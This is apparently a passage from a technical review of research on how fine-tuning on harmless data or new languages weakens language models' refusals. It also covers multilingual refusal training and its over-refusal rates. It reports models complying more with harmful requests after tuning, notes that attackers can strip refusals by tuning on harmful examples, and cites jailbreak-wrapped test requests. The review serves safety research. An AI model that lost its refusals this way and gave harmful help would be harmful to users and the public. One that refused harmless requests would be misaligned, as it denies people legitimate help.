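A model can retain a language left out of fine-tuning and still lose other skills. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish–English pairs. Its score for translation between German and English, which was not in the data, barely changed (87.6 before and 87.4 after). But its average on eight general tests fell from 66.8 to 55.8, and its score for following requests about tone, grammatical gender and length in Spanish translations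 fell from 71.1 to 32.3. Tuning with LoRA prevented about half of the drop on the general tests but almost none of the drop in following translation requests.

A method that penalises changes to important weights kept the general average at 65.1 but left the score for tone and gender requests at 35.3. Scholz and colleagues suspect that translation training keeps changing the weights that handle such requests. Source-shielded updates freeze weights instead, but they may also protect a skill less well when it is close to the new task. Adding 1,600 examples of tone and gender requests, along with some general instructions, brought the score back to 67.0. When the training examples worded the requests differently from the test, the score reached only 33.7.

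## Harmless training data in a new language and the loss of refusals

Further fine-tuning can weaken an instruct model's refusals even when the new data is harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) was an early report of this in two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, tuned on the ordinary instruction sets Alpaca and Dolly. It also found that badly chosen training settings could make models less safe. (Attackers can remove refusals on purpose by tuning on harmful examples.) *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which tuning on harmless data in new or invented languages also weakened refusals.

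Every instruction in a harmless dataset gets an answer, so training on it makes the model more likely to answer, and the loss has no term that preserves refusals. A small change to the model may be enough to remove them, because safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, according to earlier work cited in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026).

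Hawkins and colleagues' experiment, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is the closest test of how a later stage of training in a new language affects refusals. Compliance with harmful requests rose steeply in some models and fell in others, and the results in English poorly predicted those in the language of the new data.

### The same thousand examples in nine languages

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, generated 1,000 English instructions with responses, using examples from Dolly. Hawkins and colleagues checked by hand that none touched on safety. Gemini then translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

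They tuned two instruct models from each of three families: Gemma-3 (1 and 4 billion parameters), Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion), and Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion). They trained each model on each language for either one or three passes over the data, using three random seeds for each combination, which produced 324 models. The six original models and 27 from a milder setting bring the total to 357.

The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. Every model answered it in English and in its tuning language. After one pass of tuning, the six models behaved very differently:

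- Gemma-3-1B complied far more often in both tests after tuning in any language except Irish. Its harmful compliance rate frequently doubled.
- Gemma-3-4B barely changed after tuning in English. After tuning in other languages, it usually complied less in English but much more in the tuning language. The Portuguese version complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as the original did.
- Llama-3.2-1B always complied more in English, with mixed results in the tuning language.
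- Llama-3.2-3B also always complied more in English. In the tuning language, compliance rose only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish.
- Qwen3-0.6B complied less in both tests after tuning in any language except Chinese.
- Qwen3-4B generally complied less in English.

Hawkins and colleagues give exact rates for three of the models in three languages. The milder setting scales down the matrices that LoRA adds.

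| Model and tuning language | English test, before | Milder setting | Main setting | Tuning-language test, before | Milder setting | Main setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, English | 30.2 | 44.1 | 65.5 | – | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese | 30.2 | 36.8 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B, Hindi | 30.2 | 44.8 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, English | 34.5 | 35.0 | 38.4 | – | – | – |
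| Llama-3.2-1B, Portuguese | 34.5 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | 34.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, English | 83.2 | 66.8 | 69.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Portuguese | 83.2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Hindi | 83.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

In two thirds of cases, compliance in the tuning language rose by a larger factor than for the same model tuned and tested in English. Hawkins and colleagues say that other languages amplify the effect of fine-tuning. Comparing factors somewhat overstates this effect, because compliance usually started lower outside English. Gemma-3-1B's rate grew 2.5 times in Hindi and 2.2 times in English, but the rise was 25 percentage points in Hindi and 35 in English. The Portuguese result holds whether the rise is measured as a factor or in percentage points. A fourfold rise in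 Gemma-3-4B also looks large partly because the rate started low, though a model that answers four times as many harmful requests is clearly less safe.

### Why capability scores did not predict the change

Changes in general test scores after fine-tuning did not reliably indicate whether harmful compliance had risen or fallen. Hawkins and colleagues used TinyMMLU, a shortened MMLU, as the general test. In Gemma-3-1B, harmful compliance rose along with the score, and Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose while the score fell. In the other three models, compliance generally fell while the score rose or stayed level.

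There is no strong reason to expect MMLU scores and refusal rates to change together. MMLU scores a model on choosing the right answer and has no questions that it should refuse, so a model could stop refusing entirely without losing a point. TinyMMLU was also run only in English, so it doesn't measure a model's Portuguese.

A more useful check was compliance with harmless instructions. For Gemma-3-1B it hardly changed while compliance with harmful requests doubled, so a general rise in compliance doesn't explain the result. Qwen3-0.6B also became less compliant with harmless requests, which suggests that the training had damaged it, so its Hindi rate of 4.8% isn't evidence of safety. After five passes, harmful compliance often fell to zero across the models, presumably because they had stopped working.

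Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, helps check whether compliance rose outside English only because the models had become better at the language. Only tuning on Irish consistently changed perplexity on Wikipedia text in the tuning language. Tuning on Portuguese did not, so Gemma probably hadn't learned much Portuguese from 1,000 examples. It could still have become more willing to answer at length in Portuguese, which perplexity wouldn't detect.

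### Small shifts inside the models

Hawkins and colleagues also looked for a trace of the change in the models' hidden activations. They took 44 harmful and 44 harmless English prompts and computed

v = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

at a layer about 80% of the way through each model. The vector v points from "harmless" to "harmful" as the model represents them. Its drift is v after tuning minus v before. They reduced the drifts to two dimensions and measured how far each tuned model had moved.

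English tuning caused the largest shift in five of the six models, but it often left harmful compliance closest to its original level. In the two Llama models, the smallest shifts came with the largest increases in compliance. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, small shifts came with more refusals, and larger shifts came with a return to the original rate. The other two models showed no consistent relationship.

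Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a small internal shift leaves a model in an uncertain state, in which some model families comply and others refuse. This explanation is a guess based on thin data. With only nine tuning languages per model, English alone could produce much of the correlation, since it combines a large shift with little change in behavior. The measurements do show that the size of an internal shift is useless as a safety check unless one already knows how the model family reacts.

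### The training setting and the size of the model

The main training setting was strong for a dataset of this size. Hawkins and colleagues set α/r, the constant that scales LoRA's added matrices, to 8 and the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵, which they treat as roughly equivalent to a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴. They chose these values to make the models adapt fully to little data and to reveal any safety risk, so the results are closer to a bad case than a typical one.

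The paper reports that all the tuned models still drifted significantly in the milder setting, where α/r was 2, but the table doesn't quite support that. Llama-3.2-1B rose only from 34.5% to 35.0% after tuning in English, a difference of about two prompts. Gemma's increases in English also shrank a lot.

The increases in the tuning language did not shrink in the same way. With Portuguese data in the milder setting, Gemma's rate rose by less than 7 percentage points in English but went from 17.7% to 42.5% in Portuguese. Llama's Portuguese rate was the same in both settings. A developer who used the milder setting and tested only in English would have missed most of the increase.

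By contrast, Llama's compliance with Hindi requests fell from 23.0% to 13.7% in the main setting, though it rose slightly in the milder one. The harsher training may have reduced compliance by making the model worse at Hindi.

Shifts were generally smaller in the models with 3 or 4 billion parameters than in the smallest ones, except for sharp rises in Gemma-3-4B. Hawkins and colleagues also tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using English and Hindi data in the milder setting. The Qwen models again started with high compliance and ended lower. Llama-3.1-8B complied more in English after tuning, with a larger increase from English data than from Hindi data. The effect of fine-tuning is therefore also present in larger models, but there is less evidence in them that other languages amplify it.

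They found no simple rule for which languages weaken refusals the most. In the two 1-billion-parameter models, compliance in the tuning language rose more for languages with more text online. The correlations were 0.70 for Gemma and 0.84 for Llama, and none of the other ten correlations they calculated was statistically significant. A small model may need to know a language fairly well before it can give harmful help in it, which would explain the pattern.

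### Translated answers and automatic graders

The non-English results depend on two models. NLLB translated each answer into English, and the SORRY-Bench grader, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, classified whether the answer complied. Native speakers judged between 91% and 99% of a sample of these translations accurate in six of the languages, but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog. Hawkins and colleagues argue that a refusal can usually be told from an answer even in a poor translation. That seems reasonable for Portuguese, where 94% of the sampled translations were judged accurate, but less so for Irish.

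Reviewers rated 17% of the sampled Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with 1% or 2% in the other languages, which may be why results for Irish so often differed. The Hindi data also differed in style, because Hawkins and colleagues told Gemini to use everyday Hindi and no Latin script after a reviewer complained that the data was full of English words. Training on Hindi caused the largest rise in English compliance in Gemma-3-1B, but it is unclear how much of that rise came from the language and how much from the register.

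Graders can also give conflicting scores for English answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned four instruct models on English data and scored them with both the SORRY-Bench grader, which measures compliance, and Llama Guard, which detects harmful content. The two sets of scores agreed less for smaller models. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the scores often moved in opposite directions during training.

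Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because a model can respond to a harmful request with safe advice, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. But labelling errors also contribute. After tuning on multiple-choice science questions, a Qwen model answered many harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of those letters unsafe. Results also depended on the test. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful prompts.

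Hawkins and colleagues used one grader and one set of requests on models small enough for these problems to be serious. Another grader could easily reverse differences of a few points in their results, but would be much less likely to reverse a rise from 17.7% to 60.3%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that harmful answers usually increased in the first two passes over the data and declined later, so models tested after a single pass may be near their worst.

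### Which harmless examples do the damage

Because the nine datasets had the same content, Hawkins and colleagues' experiment can't show whether some harmless examples are worse than others. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, tested this on the Aya dataset, 204,000 instructions in 65 languages, and on about 200,000 examples labelled safe in a dataset for training safety filters. They scored each example x by how its activations r(x) compared with the average activations on known unsafe and safe answers:

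score = cos(r(x), unsafe average) − cos(r(x), safe average)

They combined scores from several layers because the layers that mattered most for refusals differed between languages. Then they tuned four Llama and Qwen models on the lowest-scoring fifth of the data.

These models gave about 60% fewer harmful answers on average than models tuned on randomly chosen examples. Most of that reduction came from the safety-filter data. On Aya, which is closer to what a developer would use to teach a language, the reduction works out to about 39%. The high-scoring examples were often open-ended or fictional pieces about crime, disaster or violence, with nothing explicitly unsafe in them. Removing such examples seems worthwhile, but the comparison is with random data rather than with the model before tuning, so a developer can't tell from it how much harm remains.

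### Safety training first or last

In Hawkins and colleagues' experiment, safety training always came first and the new language last. In an earlier English-only study, *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the Llama-2 7B base model on a safety task and an ordinary question-answering task, in both orders. They used three tasks of each kind, which gives nine pairs. Every dataset had 2,261 examples, each stage had 100 training steps, and they ran each sequence with three seeds.

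| Order | Ordinary task, final accuracy | Safety task, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task, then safety | 65.7 | 95.5 |
| Safety, then ordinary task | 69.2 | 77.6 |

Averaged over the nine pairs, training on the safety task last instead of first raised scores on the safety tasks by 18 points and lowered scores on the other tasks by 3.5. The first task was always forgotten more when it was the safety task, with an average drop of 17.9 points, compared with 3.8 when it was the other task.

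Some asymmetry is unsurprising, since whichever task comes last has an advantage. To explain why safety lost more, Ung and colleagues looked at the shape of the loss. At the end of a stage the gradient is close to zero, so the first-order formula for forgetting says little and the next term takes over:

change in first-task loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ ρ(H) ‖Δθ‖²

Here Δθ is the change in the weights during the second stage, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the first task's loss, and ρ(H) is its largest eigenvalue. A large ρ(H) means a sharp minimum, where small changes in the weights raise the loss quickly. Two of the three safety tasks ended in sharper minima than any of the ordinary tasks, and sharpness predicted forgetting well (R² = 0.85), though there were only six tasks. The formula also suggests that a smaller Δθ reduces forgetting, and a higher learning rate in the second stage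 did cause more forgetting.

The main limitation is that none of the safety tasks taught the model to refuse. The model labelled statements as toxic or not in the first, answered multiple-choice questions about social groups in the second, and responded gracefully to criticism of an unsafe remark in the third. Its score on the third task, the only one with open-ended answers, fell by at most 4.4 points. The largest losses were on the two question-answering tasks, where a later task in a similar format could overwrite habits such as which letter or word to choose. Briefly retraining on the safety task with 5% of its data, about 113 examples, restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

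Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured refusals directly. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA in three stages of 5,000 examples each: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They tried all six orders and tested each model on 240 harmful requests in English. For each task, the table shows the average of the two orders that end with it.

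| Last stage | Mistral, harmful compliance | Llama, harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Code | 62.5% | 22.1% |
| German summaries | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Science questions | 75.4% | 47.7% |

Every training order left both models less safe than they began. The German stage comes closest to adding a language. When German came first, Llama's compliance rose from 5.8% to 28.7%. In later positions, German either raised compliance further or changed it by no more than about a percentage point. Putting code first had almost the same effect (30.4%), so the damage may not come from the change of language. The experiment also included no test in German.

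Which order of later stages is safer can depend on the training method. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same four English tasks in two orders. With randomly selected training examples, harmful compliance ended at 7.8% in the first order and 15.5% in the second. With a method that protects important weights, it ended at 15.5% in the first order and 12.8% in the second.

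Replay preserves refusals more dependably than a well-chosen training order. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 safety examples into every stage: 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that look harmful. One version trained the model on good responses to these examples, and another trained it to reproduce the original model's output probabilities. The over-refusal rates in the table come from XSTest.

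| Treatment | Mistral, harmful compliance | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, harmful compliance | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Good responses | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Original model's outputs | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Llama was fairly safe to begin with, and copying the original model's outputs preserved its refusals with no visible downside. Mistral was not, so copying its original outputs preserved its unsafe behavior. Scores on the three new tasks were similar with every treatment, so ordinary tests would again not have revealed the difference in safety.

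The internal measurements did not predict compliance any better. In Mistral, tuning without replay and tuning on good responses rotated the direction associated with refusal by nearly the same amount (its cosine with the original was 0.74 and 0.72, respectively), but one model complied with 70% of the harmful requests and the other with 1%.

A test that combined these designs would train three models: one on refusals and then Hindi instructions, one on the same data in the opposite order, and one on all of it at once. It would then compare how often each complies with harmful requests in Hindi and English. Until someone runs this test, the advice to put safety data last or mix it into the language stage rests on English results.

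### Testing after a language stage

An English safety test alone can't show that a model is safe after it has learned to follow instructions in another language. Gemma-3-4B usually looked safer in English after the kind of tuning that made it less safe in the tuning language. English results can also worsen, as they did in every Llama-3.2 model and perhaps in the Basque experiment, so the English test is still needed.

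Each test should also run on the original model, because refusals can already be weak in a low-resource language before any further tuning, as *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* documents. The test should also include harmless prompts, or a broken model such as the Hindi version of Qwen3-0.6B will pass it. All of this is still necessary when the adapted model is merged with the original. *BYOL* (2026), a project that adapts models to low-resource languages, found that merging helped preserve English-trained behavior on bias and toxicity, but describes it as unlikely to guarantee safety in several languages by itself.

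Testing a model in two languages may not be enough. Hawkins and colleagues tested each model only in English and its tuning language, so they could not see whether Portuguese data weakened refusals in Spanish. A developer whose users write in five languages has to test all five. With SORRY-Bench that means 2,200 prompts, which cost little to run compared with training. Having native speakers check the translated prompts and read a sample of the answers will take longer, but without them the developer could not tell whether an unexpected score in Irish came from the model, the translator or the grader.

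## Refusal training in English only or in many languages

A developer who finds that a model refuses harmful requests in English but answers them in Slovenian can train it on more refusals. English refusal data is the cheapest to get. For ordinary chat, adding a small share of data in other languages is often enough, but refusals are less predictable. In an experiment with the RefusEU dataset, training on English alone worked well for a small model but left large gaps in a bigger one.

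Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU in English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. They class the last six as low-resource, although Polish and Czech have far more text online than Swahili. Language models wrote the harmful requests separately in each language, covering 14 kinds of harm in styles from slang to role play. Each training example has a request, a refusal and a harmful answer.

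They then applied DPO to 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model answered, on a test with 1,400 requests per language.

| Training data | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
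| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| All twelve, balanced | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Meta's original instruct model | – | 2.02 | 18.49 | 1.61 | 4.42 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training alone does not ensure safety in other languages, and the 70B results support this. After English-only training, the 70B model complied with 9.06% of harmful requests in the low-resource languages, twice the rate of Meta's original model, and with 19.8% in Slovenian. Balanced training lowered the average to 0.77%.

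The paper reports that balanced training gave the lowest rates at both sizes, but on the 8B model it gave the highest average of the four. In low-resource languages its rate was 5.98%, against 3.29% for English-only training. This 2.7-point gap doesn't show that English-only training is better, because each model was trained only once and even nearly identical training sets can produce a gap this large. The set without English shares 92% of its examples with the balanced set, yet the 8B model trained on it had a rate of 2.89%, about 3 points lower than with balanced training. The gap between English-only and balanced training could therefore easily be chance, though the 8-point gap at 70B is much harder to explain that way.

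That gap may also be due to size, since the balanced set is twelve times larger than the English set. Every run made three passes over its data, so balanced training also meant twelve times as many updates. The set of six high-resource languages gives a rough idea of how much size matters. It has six times as much data as the English set and none in the low-resource languages, and it lowered their rate from 9.06% to 5.18%. Adding the other six languages, which doubled the data, lowered it to 0.77%. So the languages probably matter as well as the amount of data, but a run on 34,668 English examples, or on 241 from each language, would have tested this properly.

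### One language at a time

In a separate set of 8B runs, Krasnodębska and colleagues held the amount of training data constant at 2,889 examples, used a single language per run, and tested each model in all twelve languages. Training in English led to the lowest average rate, 2.5%, followed by French at 3.5%. Lithuanian led to 15.1% and Latvian to 20.8%.

Training on English worked better than training on the language itself in seven of the other eleven languages. For example, the model trained on English complied with 6.2% of Latvian requests, and the model trained on Latvian complied with 8.1%. Most of Llama's pretraining text was in English, and probably most of its original refusal training too, which may be why the English examples worked better.

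Related languages were not a reliable substitute. Krasnodębska and colleagues point to good transfer between Polish and Czech and between Spanish and Portuguese. But the rate in Slovenian was 17.1% after training on Slovak, a fellow Slavic language, and only 1.4% after training on French, which was slightly lower than after training on Slovenian itself.

However, the French-trained model answered Slovenian requests in Slovenian only 3.4% of the time. The 8B model in the main runs also answered in the wrong language, though less often. Before training, it answered low-resource requests in the right language 84.4% of the time. This fell to 70.3% after balanced training and 47.3% after English-only training. The English-only model answered Slovak requests in Slovak just 23.4% of the time. The 70B model almost always used the right language, whatever the training data.

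Using data in a language did not prevent the problem. After training on German alone, the 8B model answered German requests in German only 17.0% of the time. The way DPO works may explain this. For a refusal c and a harmful answer r to the same request, it minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))])

where π is a response's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability before training, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Only the difference between the two terms counts. Both responses in a German pair are in German, so the loss can fall even if both become less likely, as long as the harmful one falls further. The lost probability can then go to a refusal in English.

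An English refusal gives a Slovak user no harmful help, so it is right to count it as safe. GPT-OSS-20B, the safest released model in the comparison, refused almost everything in English. But a developer who looks only at harmful compliance won't notice that the model has become worse at replying in Slovak.

### What RefusEU leaves out

General knowledge hardly changed. On Global MMLU, the averages over eleven languages fell by at most 0.3 points. A writing test gave worse news. Krasnodębska and colleagues asked for short everyday texts, such as a polite request, and had another model grade from 1 to 5 whether each answer did what the prompt asked. After balanced training, the 70B model's average in the low-resource languages fell from 4.15 to 3.31. (Several columns of these grades repeat each other exactly, so they are a poor basis for ranking the four training sets.)

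Some of the badly graded answers may have been refusals. Every RefusEU example pairs a harmful request with a refusal as the preferred response, so the model can't learn from the data when to help, and the experiment did not measure over-refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues later ran a released RefusEU model on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages. Its harmful compliance rate averaged 0.0% outside English, although Italian was the only one of those nine languages in RefusEU. Either the refusals transferred very well or the model refuses almost anything that sounds sensitive, and it is impossible to tell which from a test made up only of harmful requests.

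### A million prompts from templates

Neuwinger and colleagues released their own safety data, which includes harmless requests for this reason. They start with harmful English requests and turn them into templates, as they did for their tests. For a request asking how to get heroin through airport security, a model would replace "heroin" with a slot labelled as an illegal substance and translate the rest, which is innocuous enough that the model shouldn't refuse. Filling the slot in the new language with different drugs gives several harmful requests, and filling it with "insulin" gives a harmless one in nearly the same words.

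In some prompts, the slot is filled with something specific to the country, such as a local extremist group, using an automatically written summary of the culture. Other models check the template, the translation and the finished prompt. Each English request produces three templates per language (a main version and two paraphrases), and each template gets up to five harmful fillings. This process turned 2,500 English requests into about 1.8 million validated prompts in 44 languages. Because all of them derive from the same 2,500 requests, they are less varied than 1.8 million separately written prompts would be.

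The first training stage was supervised, on a mixture of 10.5% refusals, 16% answers to harmless but sensitive-looking requests, and the rest general instructions. The second stage was DPO on the newly trained model's own answers. For the multilingual model Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs trained it to answer harmless requests, because after the first stage it rarely gave a harmful answer that could serve as the rejected response.

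The test used translated requests from HarmBench, which was not in the training data, and harmless versions of the same templates. The figures are percentages averaged over about 60 languages.

| Instruct model | Harmful compliance, before | After supervised stage | After DPO | Over-refusal, before | After supervised stage | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
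| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |

All four models ended up complying with few harmful requests. Compliance also fell when requests were wrapped in text designed to stop a model from refusing, from 31.8% to 0.2% for Apertus-8B and from 24.6% to 0.5% for Llama. Refusal of harmless requests varied much more between models. It fell for both versions of Apertus, rose slightly for Llama, and rose from 2.7% to 19.8% for Olmo.

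Testing Olmo only in English would have been misleading both before and after training. Before training, it complied with 1.3% of harmful requests in English but 21.5% across all the languages, so its original safety training had failed to carry over. After both stages, its over-refusal rate in English was 10.1%, almost the same as the original 10.3%. The whole increase in over-refusal was in other languages, including Swahili, where the rate rose from 0.3% to 45.1%.

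The over-refusal figures probably make the problem look worse than it is, since human reviewers disagreed with about a third of the "harmless" labels. The grader also counted partial refusals. When Neuwinger and colleagues counted only outright refusals in a sample from Apertus and Llama, most of the over-refusal attributed to the supervised stage disappeared. Llama's increase also depended on the test, since its over-refusal barely rose on the matched prompts but went from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench. The OR-Bench increase may not be much of a fault, since around a fifth of the prompts in that test are arguably harmful.

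### Languages left out of the safety data

The training data covered 43 of the non-English test languages and left out 16. Harmful compliance fell to nearly the same level in both groups.

| Instruct model | 43 trained languages, before | After both stages | 16 languages left out, before | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
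| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

Many of the languages left out have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, and Galician to Portuguese, so transfer to them is unsurprising. Basque and Georgian are better evidence of transfer, because neither has a close relative among the 43 training languages. On Apertus, the rate fell from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque and to 1.3% in Georgian.

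Results in some languages were also worse than the averages suggest. Apertus still complied with 9.7% of Zulu requests, down from 12.4%, and with 6.9% of Hausa requests, down from 11.1%. Llama's compliance in Zulu fell much more, from 26.9% to 6.4%. Olmo's compliance in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was in the training data. As with the 8B model in the Basque experiment, this may be because Olmo became able to give usable answers in the language.

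In the omitted languages, the models refused more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Olmo's over-refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 28.7% in Icelandic and from 0.8% to 28.3% in Bosnian, and Llama's rose from zero to 14.8% in Irish. Harmless examples in 44 languages evidently did not teach these two models which requests to refuse in every other language.

No model in the comparison was trained on the English templates alone, so the experiment doesn't show that training in 44 languages is necessary to protect the others. The RefusEU results suggest that English-only training might have done nearly as well on models of this size. The experiment does show that refusals can spread well beyond the languages in the training data, so a developer doesn't need safety examples in every language a model supports.

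### Uneven gains on Qwen

The results were less even with four training languages. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several instruct models on harmful requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in ten languages. For ordinary supervised training, they used safe responses written by GPT-4o. They also proposed a method that needs no written responses.

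The paper's failure rate on MultiJail counts unintelligible and irrelevant answers as well as harmful ones, so it is not a measure of harmful compliance alone. These rates are for Qwen-3-8B. "Self-distillation" is the proposed method, tested with answers sampled in two ways.

| Training | Bengali (trained) | Thai | Javanese | Swahili | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 9.5% | 19.7% | 94.9% | 21.7% |
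| Supervised | 8.9% | 2.5% | 35.9% | 96.2% | 17.1% |
| Self-distillation, teacher's answers | 4.8% | 2.9% | 17.5% | 63.8% | 9.9% |
| Self-distillation, student's answers | 3.8% | 1.9% | 16.8% | 67.6% | 10.0% |

Supervised training helped in Thai, which was not in the data, but had no effect in Swahili and made Javanese worse. Javanese failures rose from 62 to 113 out of 315 requests, an increase too large to be explained by a few odd prompts. But on a second set of 500 requests, Javanese failures fell slightly, from 18.0% to 16.6%, so the damage may be limited to certain kinds of request. The Swahili failure rate stayed at 97% on that set too.

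The proposed method uses the model as its own teacher. The student receives only the request in, for example, Bengali. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that also receives the request in English and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Even without this training, the extra context reduced Qwen's failure rate on MultiJail requests from 21.7% to 5.7%.

Training then pulls the student's predictions towards the teacher's. For an answer y, sampled from either version, the loss is the average over its tokens t of

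wₜ · KL( p(· | x, y before t) ‖ p₀(· | x, x_EN, C, y before t) )

Here p is the student, p₀ the teacher, x the request, x_EN its English version and C the instruction. KL measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they match. The weight wₜ is largest where the teacher gives the next token a probability near 1 and the student gives it a low one. This concentrates training on the tokens that determine whether the student refuses or answers.

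The extra context matters more than the weights. With the student's own answers, leaving out the weights raised Qwen's average failure rate only from 10.0% to 11.1%. Giving the teacher the English request without the instruction to reason in English raised it to 15.6%.

Qin and colleagues had more success with Swahili on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The failure rate fell from 69.5% to 50.8% with supervised training and to 4.1% with self-distillation on the student's answers. But the supervised Llama was a weak baseline, because its score on a multilingual version of MMLU dropped from 48.2 to 17.7, worse than guessing among four options. The training had damaged the model badly or at least broken its answer format. Self-distillation left the score at 48.2. Self-distillation has to generate answers during training, which made one pass over the data take almost three times as long on Qwen. Even so,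 when each method had 30 minutes on one processor, Qwen's failure rate was 11.0% with self-distillation and 18.3% with supervised training.

On Qwen, the Swahili failure rate after training on the student's answers was 67.6%, made up of 61.0 points of invalid answers and 6.7 points of unsafe ones. In one example from Qin and colleagues, the model identified the harm in its English reasoning and then produced incoherent Swahili. They do not give the same breakdown for the supervised model, whose 96.2% failure rate could also be mostly invalid answers. A Swahili speaker would get little use from either model, so adding Swahili text to the training data is more urgent than adding refusals.

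### What a late safety stage can repair

The template experiment was a late safety stage, since it started from models that developers had already trained to refuse. It closed most of the gaps between languages that the earlier training had left. Neuwinger and colleagues also ran the same two stages on the base version of Apertus-8B, which had no earlier safety training. That model ended with 1.5% harmful compliance and 7.7% over-refusal, compared with 1.4% and 6.3% when they started from the instruct version. The developer's safety training therefore made little difference to the final refusals, and later training can close gaps it leaves.

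RefusEU supports the same conclusion for the small model. Meta's original 8B model complied with 18.5% of harmful requests in the low-resource languages, and all four training sets produced models with much lower rates. The comparison somewhat favors the new models, because the test requests came from the same process as the training requests. At 70B, the English-only model did worse than Meta's original, so a late training stage in too few languages can fail to restore a model's earlier ability to refuse.

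The template training also lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 84.0% to 68.5% for Llama and from 63.3% to 51.4% for Apertus-8B. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instructions in the mixture caused the drop, and one of their comparisons supports this. The base version of Apertus-v1.5 scored 67.6% before training, 66.8% after supervised training on the safety data alone, and 58.0% when the mixture also included the general instructions. A developer with better instruction data might avoid much of the loss.

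For a large model, training on refusals only in English seems like a poor choice. A better start is to train on refusals and harmless requests in a broad selection of languages, which the template method makes easy to produce. The selection should include languages unrelated to the major European ones, since transfer to Apertus was weakest in Zulu and Hausa. The developer still has to test the model in every language that users will write in. If the model answers in gibberish, as Qwen did in Swahili, the developer has to teach it the language before testing its refusals again.

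## Why refusals weaken in low-resource languages

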